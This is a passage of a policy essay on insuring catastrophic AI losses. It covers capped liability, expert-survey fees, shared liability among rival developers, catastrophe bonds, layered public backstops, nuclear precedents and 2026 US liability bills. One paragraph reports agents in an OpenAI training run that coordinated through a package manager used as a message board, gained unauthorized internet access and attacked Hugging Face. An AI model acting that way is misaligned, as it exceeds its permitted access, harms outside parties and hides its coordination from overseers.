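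*The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but not correlated claims from a fault in a widely used model. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

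Proposals to cover larger losses differ mainly in whose money they would use: the developer's, its rivals', investors' or the state's.

### Capped liability and compulsory insurance

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) adapts the American nuclear scheme to AI. Developers would be liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the use of biological or other weapons of mass destruction, or harm to critical infrastructure.

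Liability would be strict, although the developer could argue that a victim had failed to limit their own losses. It would also be exclusive, so if a power company's AI system caused such an event, victims could claim only from the developer of the underlying model. Trout reasons that developers can usually prevent these accidents most cheaply, and that the companies using their models can do less to prevent them as the systems act more independently.

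The law would also cap the developer's liability. Trout argues that a company can never pay more than it has, so a cap well above its wealth would reduce victims' compensation only slightly, while compulsory insurance would increase it. He doubts that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects that they would simply scale back their work.

Developers have since become much richer. CBS News reports that Anthropic's share offering is expected to value it at more than $1 trillion, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts its money on hand at $131 billion. A $200 billion cap would be at most a fifth of that valuation, so it could spare the company damages it was able to pay. But much of the $1 trillion might vanish after a catastrophe, and Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing.

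Besides limited wealth, Trout's reasons for making insurance compulsory include the winner's curse, the tendency for the most optimistic bidder to win an auction and regret it. Suppose a new kind of model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and five developers each make their own estimate of that chance. The developer that estimates 1 in 10,000 will see the least reason to delay, and may win the market because it underestimates the risk the most. If insurance is compulsory, that developer must pay a premium based on an insurer's estimate of the risk instead of relying on its own.

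Insurers would almost certainly have to pool their capacity to cover such losses, as they do for American reactors. Trout sees an advantage in pooling, because competing insurers have little reason to fund safety research that helps their rivals and may lose customers if they impose strict conditions. A single pool selling compulsory cover would have neither problem, so it could inspect developers, fund research and lobby for tougher regulation. A regulator could control the pool's prices to stop it from overcharging, or developers could insure one another through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. In a later paper, Trout predicts that compulsory insurance would produce either a mutual or a joint association of insurers.

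An industry body can have considerable power over its members. Trout cites a case in which a utility did not heed warnings from INPO, the nuclear industry's inspectorate. INPO then showed the warnings to the utility's board and the federal regulator, which led to the firing of the utility's two top executives.

The main weakness is the small amount of cover. If insurers sold $500 million of cover against a $200 billion cap, they would pay 0.25 percent of the largest possible claim. They would have good reason to help prevent the first $500 million of damage, but no financial reason to keep a $10 billion loss from growing to $100 billion. Trout therefore leaves strictly uninsurable risks to the state.

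### A state fee based on expert surveys

Trout's second proposal is for the government to insure developers directly and charge them a fee for each large training run. The scheme would apply above a threshold of "effective compute", the number of calculations used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A government agency would estimate the damage from various disasters, and regularly surveyed experts would estimate how likely a model trained with a given amount of computing was to cause each one. If the experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000, the expected loss, and so the fee for covering it, would be $100 million.

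The survey would include the developers because they know the most about their own systems, though they also have the most to gain from understating the danger. Nobody can check an answer about a disaster that may never happen, so Trout would pay respondents according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Drazen Prelec published in 2004.

Each respondent answers a question, such as whether a certain training run has more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster, and also predicts how everyone else will answer. The rule rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Anyone who chooses answer *k* earns log(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ), where x̄ₖ is the share of respondents who choose *k* and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it.

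| Answer | Share who gave it | Typical prediction | Score (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 25% | +0.47 |
| No | 60% | 75% | −0.22 |

"Yes" scores higher even though most people answered "no". A second score rewards accurate predictions of how people will answer. It is the sum of x̄ₖ log(yₖ/x̄ₖ) over all the answers, where x̄ₖ is the share of people who gave answer k and yₖ is the share the respondent predicted. The score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. Someone who predicted 25 percent "yes" and 75 percent "no" would score −0.05.

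The rule encourages honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A researcher who is worried about a model has probably seen something that worried some colleagues too, so she expects worry to be more common than the average respondent will predict. That makes "yes" her best answer. If she isn't worried, her best answer is "no" for the same reason.

This works only if respondents have nothing else at stake and expect most others to be honest. A developer that could cut its fee by $10 million by understating the risk would ignore a $10,000 reward for honesty. Trout suggests paying much larger rewards, or leaving out a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. Leaving them out would remove the reason to understate the risk, but a developer could then raise its rivals' fees by exaggerating it. Trout would also have independent experts greatly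 outnumber developers, fine anyone who colluded and reward whistleblowers. Participants would not be allowed to survey experts themselves just beforehand, because they could then predict which answers would be common.

The fee could be badly wrong even if every expert answered honestly. The Bayesian Truth Serum gives experts a reason to think hard and report what they believe, but it cannot correct a mistake they all share. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing, although he says the available studies are consistent with the theory.

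The fee could also become impossible to pay if it covered human extinction. At the $5 million per life that the Congressional Budget Office used for reactor accidents, the deaths of 340 million Americans would be a loss of $1.7 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of that would add $1.7 billion to the fee for a single training run. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which the median expert put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5 percent. If that risk were spread evenly over 1,000 training runs, it would add $85 billion to the fee for each run, which would amount to a ban.

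A government could not compensate anyone after such an event, so this part of the fee would be a tax on risk rather than an insurance premium, a description Trout accepts. The tax could still be worthwhile if it made developers more careful.

The fee would reward a developer for better safeguards only if the survey had separate questions about each company. Trout's sample question covers any AI trained with a given amount of computing, so a developer that took more care would not lower its own fee. He found the same flaw in the old federal fee for nuclear plants.

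Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research through a matching method called quadratic financing. Developers choose which projects to support, and each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If one developer gives $4 million, the project receives $4 million and the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. Research that helps several developers therefore attracts the most public money. But because there are so few developers, they could easily agree to support one another's favourite projects.

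### Money from rivals and investors

Friedman proposes a backstop funded by the industry instead of the government. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. American states already do something similar when an insurer fails, requiring the surviving insurers to pay its customers' claims.

If a developer owed $100 billion and could pay only $30 billion, its rivals would owe the remaining $70 billion in proportion to the risk each posed. A rival that accounted for 30 percent of that risk would owe $21 billion, and one that accounted for 10 percent would owe $7 billion. Bills of this size could ruin another developer, whose unpaid share would then fall on the others or on the victims.

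The same prospect gives rivals a strong reason to watch one another. Friedman expects them to share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI systems, agree on safety practices and perhaps set up a mutual insurer. Developers now gain nothing by giving a competitor a safety tool, but they would gain if the tool made a $21 billion bill less likely. Competition law might block such agreements, so he suggests an explicit exemption.

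Friedman would estimate a developer's risk from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. These are easy to check, but they reflect a developer's size more than its caution. Two developers of the same size would owe the same amount after a rival's accident, even if one spent twice as much on safety.

Moral hazard would be lowest if rivals had to pay only after the responsible developer had run out of money. But Friedman sees a case for stepping in earlier, because a bankrupt developer might have been close to an important safety discovery, and a less scrupulous company could buy its technology. The law could instead set a fixed amount above which rivals pay, and treat their payments as loans. This would resemble the rescue of TEPCO, which also protected shareholders and lenders.

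*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) describes catastrophe bonds for AI, which would raise money from investors before any accident. A developer would pay investors a yearly coupon, and a separate company would hold the investors' money in safe assets. If a defined catastrophe occurred, that money would be used to pay claims, so victims would not have to depend on the developer's solvency.

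Each developer's coupon would rise or fall with an independent rating of its safety practices, the Catastrophic Risk Index. AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2 percent of the investors' money each year and a coupon of 10 to 14 percent, five to seven times the expected loss. Britain's Pool Re paid 2.32 times the expected loss on its latest terrorism bond. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover.

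That would pay at most 0.5% of a $100 billion loss. Regulation and growing confidence might expand the market to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, according to AI Frontiers, but that would still cover at most 5% of the loss.

The incentive to take care would also be modest at first. If each developer had $100 million of cover, and the safest paid annual premiums of 10 percent while the riskiest paid 14 percent, the difference would be $4 million a year, which is small compared with the hundreds of millions developers already spend on safety research and compliance. The audits might matter more than the discount, because investors would want to see information that developers now keep private.

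Supporters also hope that the bonds' price would show how dangerous investors think AI is. If nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, AI Frontiers argues, that would suggest that developers and regulators had underestimated the risk. It might equally mean that investors could not judge the risk. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, doubt that the price would reveal much, because developers know far more than outsiders and someone must still do the expensive work of assessing the developers. Investors may also avoid the bonds because an AI catastrophe would probably hurt their technology shares too, which a hurricane usually would not.

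### A layered scheme with the state at the top

A July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues combines several of these ideas. Its 37 authors include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and staff of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. Not all of them endorse every claim. The report is mostly about ordinary losses, such as leaked data and improper refunds. It describes billions of dollars of cover for these losses as achievable by 2030. For catastrophes, it suggests a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and a government backstop.

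The authors worry most that insurers would withdraw after a disaster, as they did from terrorism cover in 2001. They say that in the worst case, $100 billion of direct damage could lead to several trillion dollars in lost economic output if businesses could no longer insure their use of AI. Their own example supports a much smaller multiple. They put the direct losses of life and property on September 11 at $56 billion in 2026 dollars and the total cost at about $150 billion, or 2.7 times as much. A $3 trillion cost from $100 billion of damage would be 30 times as much. They also describe the American economy as increasingly a leveraged bet on AI. A market crash after a disaster could raise the multiple, but not necessarily to 30.

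A mutual could collect money before a disaster. Six developers would each have to pay about $333 million a year to build a $20 billion fund in ten years, ignoring investment returns. If a disaster happened after three years, the fund would hold $6 billion. Trout and colleagues expect the mutual to pay for safety research as well, and to be independent enough of any one developer to act as a check on it.

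CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered backstop based on the Price-Anderson Act rather than on the terrorism programme, which gives insurers free reinsurance. It credits Trout and colleagues with a sketch that has roughly $500 million of private retention and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. However, Trout and colleagues give $500 million and about $13 billion as the sizes of the nuclear layers, and they say the proportions in their diagram of layered AI coverage are illustrative. The amounts are therefore best treated as assumptions. The following example uses a $20 billion pool with six equal members and a $100 billion loss.

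| Band of loss | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500m | The developer that caused the loss, or its insurers | $0.5bn |
| Next $20bn | Six developers, about $3.3bn each | $20.0bn |
| Above $20.5bn | The state | $79.5bn |

The bottom layer is about as much as Kalinich thinks insurers could absorb from one company. In the middle layer, each developer would owe $3.3 billion, 21 times the $158 million that American reactor owners owe per reactor, mainly because so few developers would share the bill. Anthropic could pay its share with 2.5 percent of its money on hand. If the developer that caused the disaster went bankrupt before paying, either the other five would owe $4 billion each, or the pool would shrink to $16.7 billion and the state's share would rise to $82.8 billion.

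Taxpayers would bear almost four-fifths of the loss. Reducing their share to half would require a pool of $49.5 billion, or $8.25 billion per developer. Another option is to adopt Friedman's rule and make the responsible developer exhaust its own money first. If it could pay $60 billion, the pool would cover the next $20 billion and the state would pay only the last $20 billion. Without this rule, taxpayers could pay $79.5 billion for an accident caused by a company with more than $100 billion in the bank.

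CSIS and Trout et al. both describe the federal government as backing the nuclear pool, but the law does not require anyone to pay above the liability limit. A firm guarantee for AI would therefore go further than the nuclear law they use as a model.

In return, the state could set security requirements and disclosure rules and charge a premium, all of which Trout and colleagues mention. If the chance of the $100 billion disaster were 1 in 100 a year, premiums would have to total $795 million a year to cover the state's expected cost, or $132.5 million from each developer. That is less than 1 percent of the $16.3 billion in revenue Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026. At 1 in 1,000, each developer would owe $13.25 million a year. The government could also give private insurers summary results from classified tests they cannot run themselves, such as tests of how much an AI model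 would help someone build a biological weapon.

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare the backstop in advance but introduce it in stages. The government would first build a national database of AI incidents and identify which losses insurers refuse to cover, then use this information to set the size of the layers. CSIS says that if a private market develops without help, the backstop will never pay out and will cost nothing.

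Collecting the data first is sensible, but a database of incorrect invoices and medical codes will help little in estimating how often AI might cause a $100 billion loss. Even an unused guarantee could encourage developers and their lenders to take more risk.

### Who inspects, and what triggers payment

The designs differ as much in how they would detect danger and decide claims as in where the money comes from.

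| Design | First payer | Does the price follow risk? | Who inspects | What triggers payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | The developer's insurers | Yes, if insurers can judge it | A pool of insurers | A legally defined Critical AI Occurrence |
| State indemnity fee | The state | Through the expert survey | Surveyed experts, without routine inspections | A disaster covered by the programme |
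| Shared residual liability | The responsible developer | Rivals' shares follow a risk formula | Rival developers | Damages above what the developer can pay, or a set amount |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | Through a safety rating | Independent auditors | A court award, a measured event or industry-wide losses |
| Layered scheme | The developer or its insurers | Only if the pool or state charges by risk | Insurers, a mutual and licensed verifiers | An official's certification |

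CSIS favours inspections by independent verification organizations, private bodies that a government licenses to check AI systems against measurable standards. Connecticut has authorized its consumer protection department to license up to five of these bodies in a pilot programme from July 2027. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, paid for the CSIS paper.

The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as banks shopped for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS answers that verifiers would need a public licence, and that laws could bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules would remove some conflicts of interest, but a verifier could still be lenient to keep a customer, since unlike an insurer it would not have to pay for any resulting accident.

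The trigger matters most when it is unclear who is to blame. Suppose criminals use a widely available AI model to shut down a regional power grid, causing $100 billion of damage. Under Trout's compulsory insurance, the attack could count as a Critical AI Occurrence because it hit critical infrastructure, and victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Friedman's scheme leaves the ordinary liability rules unchanged, so if a court blamed only the criminals, neither the developer nor its rivals would owe anything.

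A catastrophe bond that depended on a court award would not pay in that case either. One tied to a measured event, such as the length of the blackout, could pay within days, but it might also pay when AI had played little part. As a compromise, AI Frontiers suggests moving the money into escrow when the event occurs and releasing it after a court rules on liability. That would protect the money during the case, but victims would still have to wait.

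Under the layered scheme, an official would have to certify the attack. CSIS wants Congress to specify in advance what kind of model failure qualifies, how large the combined losses must be and who decides. It cites the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack was an act of war, which involved about $1.4 billion and was not settled until January 2024. The grid attack would raise a similar problem, since a model that helped the criminals had done what its users asked, and someone would have to decide whether its failure to refuse was a "model failure".

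Counting losses could be just as contentious. Suppose a faulty update to one model corrupts the accounts of 10,000 businesses and each loses $2 million. If the law treats this as one event, the loss is $20 billion, and the industry pool pays $19.5 billion of it. If the law treats it as 10,000 events, each loss is far below the $500 million retention, and the pool and the state pay nothing.

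## Where the precedents fit frontier AI and where they fail

Most designs for an AI backstop borrow from the Price-Anderson Act, which governs an industry where one licensed operator is responsible for each accident and the owners of 95 reactors share the cost of the larger ones. Frontier AI has only a few developers to share costs, and the United States does not license them. Several parties may also be responsible for a single AI accident.

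### Finding the responsible party

A reactor has a known site and a licensed operator, and instruments outside the fence can measure a leak. An AI loss, by contrast, may involve the company that trained the model, another that adapted it, a business that deployed it and a criminal who instructed it. AI agents are systems that act on their own through other software. Keith (2026) reported in *Panel* that experts at a Washington panel in October 2026 said liability might be harder to establish if a user had directed an agent to do wrong, if several parties had modified an open model, or if nobody had intended the harm.

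According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), one of the largest providers now tells business customers in its contracts that they are "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause binds the customer but not third parties, so a stranger whose bank account the agent emptied could still sue the developer if the law allowed the claim.

Congress could direct all claims to the developer, as Trout proposes, so that victims would have one company to pursue and insurers would have one policy to write. But a reactor operator controls its plant at all times, whereas a developer that has published a model for anyone to download cannot recall it or see how people use it.

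A draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would treat businesses that substantially modify a model or intentionally misuse it as developers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). If a developer and a business both contributed to the harm, victims could collect the full amount from either. That would give victims a second source of money, but both companies would need insurance against the same loss, which would use up scarce insurance capacity twice. Nuclear law avoids this by having the operator's insurance cover its suppliers as well.

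Victims would also struggle to get evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the developer holds the records of a model's design and training. If a criminal runs a downloaded model on a private computer, there may be no records at all.

The European Union has tried to make such claims easier. It revised its Product Liability Directive but never adopted a proposed AI Liability Directive (Tran, 2026, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*). The revised directive treats software as a product but compensates individuals rather than companies, so a bank that lost money through a faulty model would have to rely on other laws.

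Tran's main concern is harm that crosses borders, for example when a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American model and the chatbot gives dangerous advice. Radiation can cross borders too, and some countries have treaties on nuclear liability, but AI has no equivalent. The American terrorism programme pays, with few exceptions, only for damage in the United States. If an AI backstop had the same limit and $60 billion of a $100 billion loss fell abroad, the backstop could cover at most $40 billion. Foreign victims would compete with Americans for the developer's own money.

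### Six developers instead of 95 reactors

A pool of AI developers would spread risk poorly because it would have so few members. If members' losses were independent and all had the same variance, the average loss in a pool of six developers would have about 16 times the variance of the average loss in a pool of 95 reactors.

AI developers' losses may not be independent, because different companies' systems might share vulnerabilities, as the experts at the October panel warned. If the correlation between their losses were 0.3, six developers would spread risk no better than 2.4 independent ones. Reactors share designs and suppliers too, but a common fault rarely makes several plants fail on the same day, whereas one method of defeating safeguards might work against several companies' models within hours.

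Suppose criminals use such a method on models from three of the six developers, and the pool owes $20 billion for each of the three disasters. Each member would owe $10 billion, so the three companies already facing claims would have to provide half the pool's money. If three of the 95 reactors had accidents, their owners would provide only about 3 percent of the nuclear pool's money.

Raising the money could also be difficult. A reactor owner can offer its plant as security for an unpaid premium. An AI developer could offer its model, but that security might be worthless if the government ordered the model offline. The largest developers do have more money than many utilities, so a pool with few members is more practical than it might seem.

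A small pool also gives its members a stronger reason to watch one another, since each would pay a sixth of a shared loss rather than about 1 percent. But American utilities mostly served separate territories when they founded INPO, so they lost few customers by helping one another. AI developers compete for the same customers, and Congress may not grant the antitrust exemption that Friedman suggests. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Josh Hawley answered such proposals with "no, no, no", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

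### Insurance before regulation

A reactor owner needs a licence to operate, and the licence requires proof of financial protection. Nuclear insurers therefore cover plants that federal engineers have already reviewed and that the government can close.

Congress has passed no comparable law for AI. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that would make developers test their most powerful models, publish the findings and submit the models to independent evaluation. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if a judge approved and the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

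CSIS says insurers also cannot see which AI models their business customers run, or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist. If Congress created a backstop now, taxpayers would cover the worst losses of an industry that neither a licensing agency nor its insurers had properly inspected. Congress could avoid this by making inspection a condition of coverage.

Inspections would have to be more frequent for frontier AI than for reactors. A reactor's basic design stays the same for decades, but AI developers replace their leading models within months, so an insurer's assessment could soon be out of date.

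The danger can also begin before a model's release. Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the panel about an OpenAI training run between May and July 2026. Agents in that run coordinated by using a software package manager as a message board, gained unauthorized access to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A backstop that covered only released models would exclude an accident like this. Cover would need to start when training starts, much as a reactor is covered before it produces any electricity.

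### Harm that nobody could pay for

No compensation scheme could cover some of the harms people fear from AI. Levine (2025) observed in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that if AI wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to sue, so nobody would pay. A less extreme disaster could still ruin the developer, its insurers and the government's finances together. The nuclear precedent offers little help with such losses, because even the largest estimates of reactor damage assume a functioning state survives to organize payment.

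Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts address these risks through punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. A developer would pay them after an accident that did limited harm but could plausibly have been a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them without either.

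The simplest version of the calculation sets the developer's expected payments equal to the expected harm. Let *q* be the yearly chance of the catastrophe, *H* its cost and *p* the yearly chance of a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit. The extra award after each such near miss would be *qH*/*p*.

| Chance of catastrophe | Cost | Chance of near miss | Extra award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10tn | 1 in 100 | $1bn |
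| 1 in 50,000 | $10tn | 1 in 100 | $20bn |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10tn | 1 in 10,000 | $100bn |

The advantage is that a developer would face the cost of an uninsurable risk while the company still existed and could pay. It could also lower its expected bill by preventing near misses, which are more common than catastrophes and easier to study. The attack on Hugging Face might count as a near miss, since it did limited damage but showed that a developer had lost control of its agents.

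However, a jury would have to estimate *q* with no better evidence than an insurer has. In the table, raising that estimate twentyfold raises the award by $19 billion. If near misses are very rare, the award becomes large enough to bankrupt many developers, which brings back the judgment-proof problem. The award could also be unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be lawful. If a near miss did $10 million of harm, a $1 billion award would be 100 times the loss.

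### Who certifies an AI catastrophe

A backstop for AI needs a trigger, a legal test for when public money becomes available. Triggers have caused trouble even in the nuclear industry, where accidents can be measured. The NRC decided that Three Mile Island, the most serious accident in the American nuclear industry's history, was not an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The operator therefore did not have to waive its legal defences, though the insurers paid claims anyway.

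A test that depends on who caused the loss, and why, is harder to apply. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and disabled tens of thousands of computers at the drug company Merck. ACE American and Merck's other property insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents, and the US government had blamed the Russian military for the attack.

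In *Merck v. ACE*, a New Jersey court ruled for Merck in 2021, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. The appeals court held that the exclusion required some involvement in military action, and that a cyberattack that reached Merck through civilian accounting software did not meet that requirement. The parties settled six and a half years after the attack, before the state's supreme court could rule.

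The insurers had relied on wording meant for armed conflict. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies and to specify how the parties will decide whether a state was responsible. Clearer wording reduces disputes about what a policy means, but someone still has to establish who launched the attack.

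An AI backstop that covered "catastrophic model failure" would invite a similar dispute whenever criminals had misused a model. Merck benefited from the rule that courts read an ambiguous policy against the insurer. Victims of an AI disaster could not count on that advantage against the state, because American courts usually give a narrow reading to laws that expose the Treasury to claims.

The thresholds in Anthropic's draft are easier to apply, at least after the event, because investigators can count deaths and add up damage without knowing anyone's motive. The draft uses them to decide when the government may block a model, which requires predicting harm. A compensation law could apply them to harm that had already happened, but it would still need a rule about cause. Otherwise a $2 billion factory fire could qualify because someone had used an AI model to schedule the maintenance.

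The US Treasury both certifies terrorist attacks and pays for the losses, so it has a financial reason to refuse certification. An AI law could let a tribunal decide instead, as Britain does, and set a deadline, since a hospital whose computers have failed cannot wait six years to learn whether the event qualifies.

### The dispute over an AI backstop

Trout and colleagues argue that a backstop encourages private insurers to enter a market and take on more risk. It also lets the government demand something in return for covering the worst losses. They say this worked for nuclear power, and that the scheme has earned the government a modest net profit.

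The nuclear record supports only part of this, because cover grew through the reactor owners' compulsory pool rather than through insurers. The backstop did bring companies into nuclear power, and Congress later used that bargain to make them pay more. Any insurer looks profitable before its first large claim, so the government's profit is little evidence that the price was right.

The main objection is that a backstop could give some of the world's richest companies a guarantee they pay little or nothing for. Tran asks what would justify using public money to underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccination and renewable energy, does not clearly produce public goods. Supporters could reply that the public would be protecting victims rather than developers, but this is convincing only if a developer has to spend its own money first. Otherwise some of the benefit goes to the developer's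 shareholders and to the lenders and computing suppliers it owes.

Charging for the guarantee would weaken this objection, but the government would need to know what to charge. *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (Tufts Now, 2026) reports that insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents and fear that losses could be extremely high. This lack of data is the strongest reason to think a backstop is premature. A price set too low could last for decades because the companies that benefit from it will defend it.

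Waiting also has a drawback, because an industry that asks for help just after a disaster, as the airlines did in 2001, has a strong bargaining position. CSIS's plan to prepare a backstop and introduce it in stages is a reasonable response. Congress could decide who pays first, who inspects and who certifies a disaster without knowing how often disasters will happen, and set the amounts once it has better data.

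Others expect the market to solve the problem. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Many existing policies cover AI losses without mentioning them, which the professors call "silent" insurance. They expect policies written expressly for AI to grow as cyber insurance did, from almost nothing to a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They also recommend analysing each type of liability separately, so that a problem with one does not make all AI risks look uninsurable.

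This is persuasive for ordinary losses. Insurers have often taken years to learn how to cover a new liability, so their early refusals are poor evidence of what they will eventually sell. But many are now adding AI exclusions to their general policies, which reduces the silent cover. Even if all $16.6 billion went to a single $100 billion disaster, it would pay for only a sixth of the losses. CSIS adds that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security well enough to improve it.

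In work on regulation by insurance, Trout examines when insured companies take more care than uninsured ones. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices more than offset the moral hazard that coverage creates.

Trout expects insurance to work best for catastrophic accidents that hurt people who are not the developer's customers. If a chatbot gives its users bad advice, they can switch to a competitor, so the developer already has a commercial reason to improve it. People who lose electricity because criminals misused a model may never have been customers, so they cannot punish the developer by leaving. Insurance can then give the developer an incentive that competition does not.

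Even so, he thinks the benefit is unlikely to appear without a carefully designed mandate. He would rather require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialized mutual, than impose a broad requirement for modest cover. A pure captive, an insurer that a developer owns and that covers only that developer's risks, would not satisfy the mandate, because the developer would still be paying for its own losses. Critics of regulation by insurance point to insurers that underpriced cover to win customers, or that encouraged customers to complete checklists or hide information. A single mutual would have less reason to underprice, but its members might prefer not to disclose one another's failures.

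A backstop that began at $500 million would leave such a mutual with little at stake in the largest accidents. A higher threshold would preserve its incentive, provided the developers could pay.

### Four kinds of relief

In 2026 the American debate was mostly about who should face lawsuits and penalties. Several proposals would have reduced developers' responsibility in different ways. An exemption means the developer owes nothing for certain harms, while a cap limits what it owes. Regulatory leniency means agencies impose smaller penalties or none, but victims can still sue. A backstop adds public money but does not by itself reduce what the developer owes.

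The table applies each to a $100 billion loss for which a court holds the developer responsible. The developer can pay $60 billion.

| Rule | Developer pays victims | State pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $60bn | None | $40bn |
| Exemption | None | None | $100bn |
| Cap of $20bn | $20bn | None | $80bn |
| Regulatory leniency | $60bn | None | $40bn |
| Backstop above what the developer can pay | $60bn | $40bn | None |
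| Cap of $20bn with a backstop | $20bn | $80bn | None |

Adding a $20 billion cap to the backstop would cost taxpayers another $40 billion and give the victims nothing extra.

A federal policy proposal summarized by The Fulcrum would exempt AI developers from responsibility when a third party misuses their tools. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a more demanding exemption, in which companies receive immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. Those companies would be freer to discuss their mistakes, but victims would bear their own losses unless a fund compensated them.

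### The American turn to liability in 2026

The Trump administration opposed new AI rules and presented liability as the alternative. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that "the best way to guarantee safety" was to make developers liable for what they build (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also argued that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. This position is hard to reconcile with exempting developers from liability.

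Existing law may be too weak for this. The main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent acts on its own. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

On October 1 Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill to close part of this gap. It would punish companies that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers who failed to add reasonable safeguards would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. A developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing under that provision, even if the agent did enormous damage.

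Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released on October 7, goes further and would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue. Its standard resembles the strict liability that most states apply to nuclear accidents. The Future of Life Institute defends strict liability in its own model bill, arguing that frontier AI, like blasting, carries grave risks that reasonable care cannot eliminate.

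Strict liability can also raise the cost of insurance. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) argues that strict liability would greatly increase duplicated coverage, and that the people it is meant to protect could end up worse off if the gain in safety were smaller than the added cost. For example, a patient with health insurance might pay twice to cover the same hospital bill, once through premiums and again through higher software prices that fund the developer's liability insurance. This objection is weaker for catastrophes, because few people hold insurance that would pay for them.

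If Congress adopted Trahan's rule, developers would probably have a stronger argument for a cap or a backstop, much like the one power companies made in the 1950s.

The administration soon changed its own position. On October 9 its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, or face unspecified consequences (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). On November 12 task force officials advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months, because they feared that the existing standards for taking action after cyber incidents discouraged companies from sharing information (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*).

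The November advice, known from an unnamed official's account of a private meeting, was a form of regulatory leniency. It did not promise public money or stop victims from suing.

Leniency can encourage reporting if companies must report to receive it. Suppose a developer finds that its agents have broken into another company's computers, which carries a $100 million penalty. If outsiders have a 20 percent chance of discovering the incident, hiding it would cost the developer $20 million on average, $80 million less than reporting it. Waiving the penalty only for companies that report would remove the advantage of hiding, while waiving it for everyone would give the developer no new reason to come forward.

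Private lawsuits would still discourage disclosure, because a report could alert the victims. Weil's proposed punitive damages would make this worse, since they would impose the largest penalties for the near misses that regulators most want to hear about. Insurers need the same reports to estimate how often accidents happen. Congress could require reporting and punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself, which would protect reporting without taking away the victims' claims.
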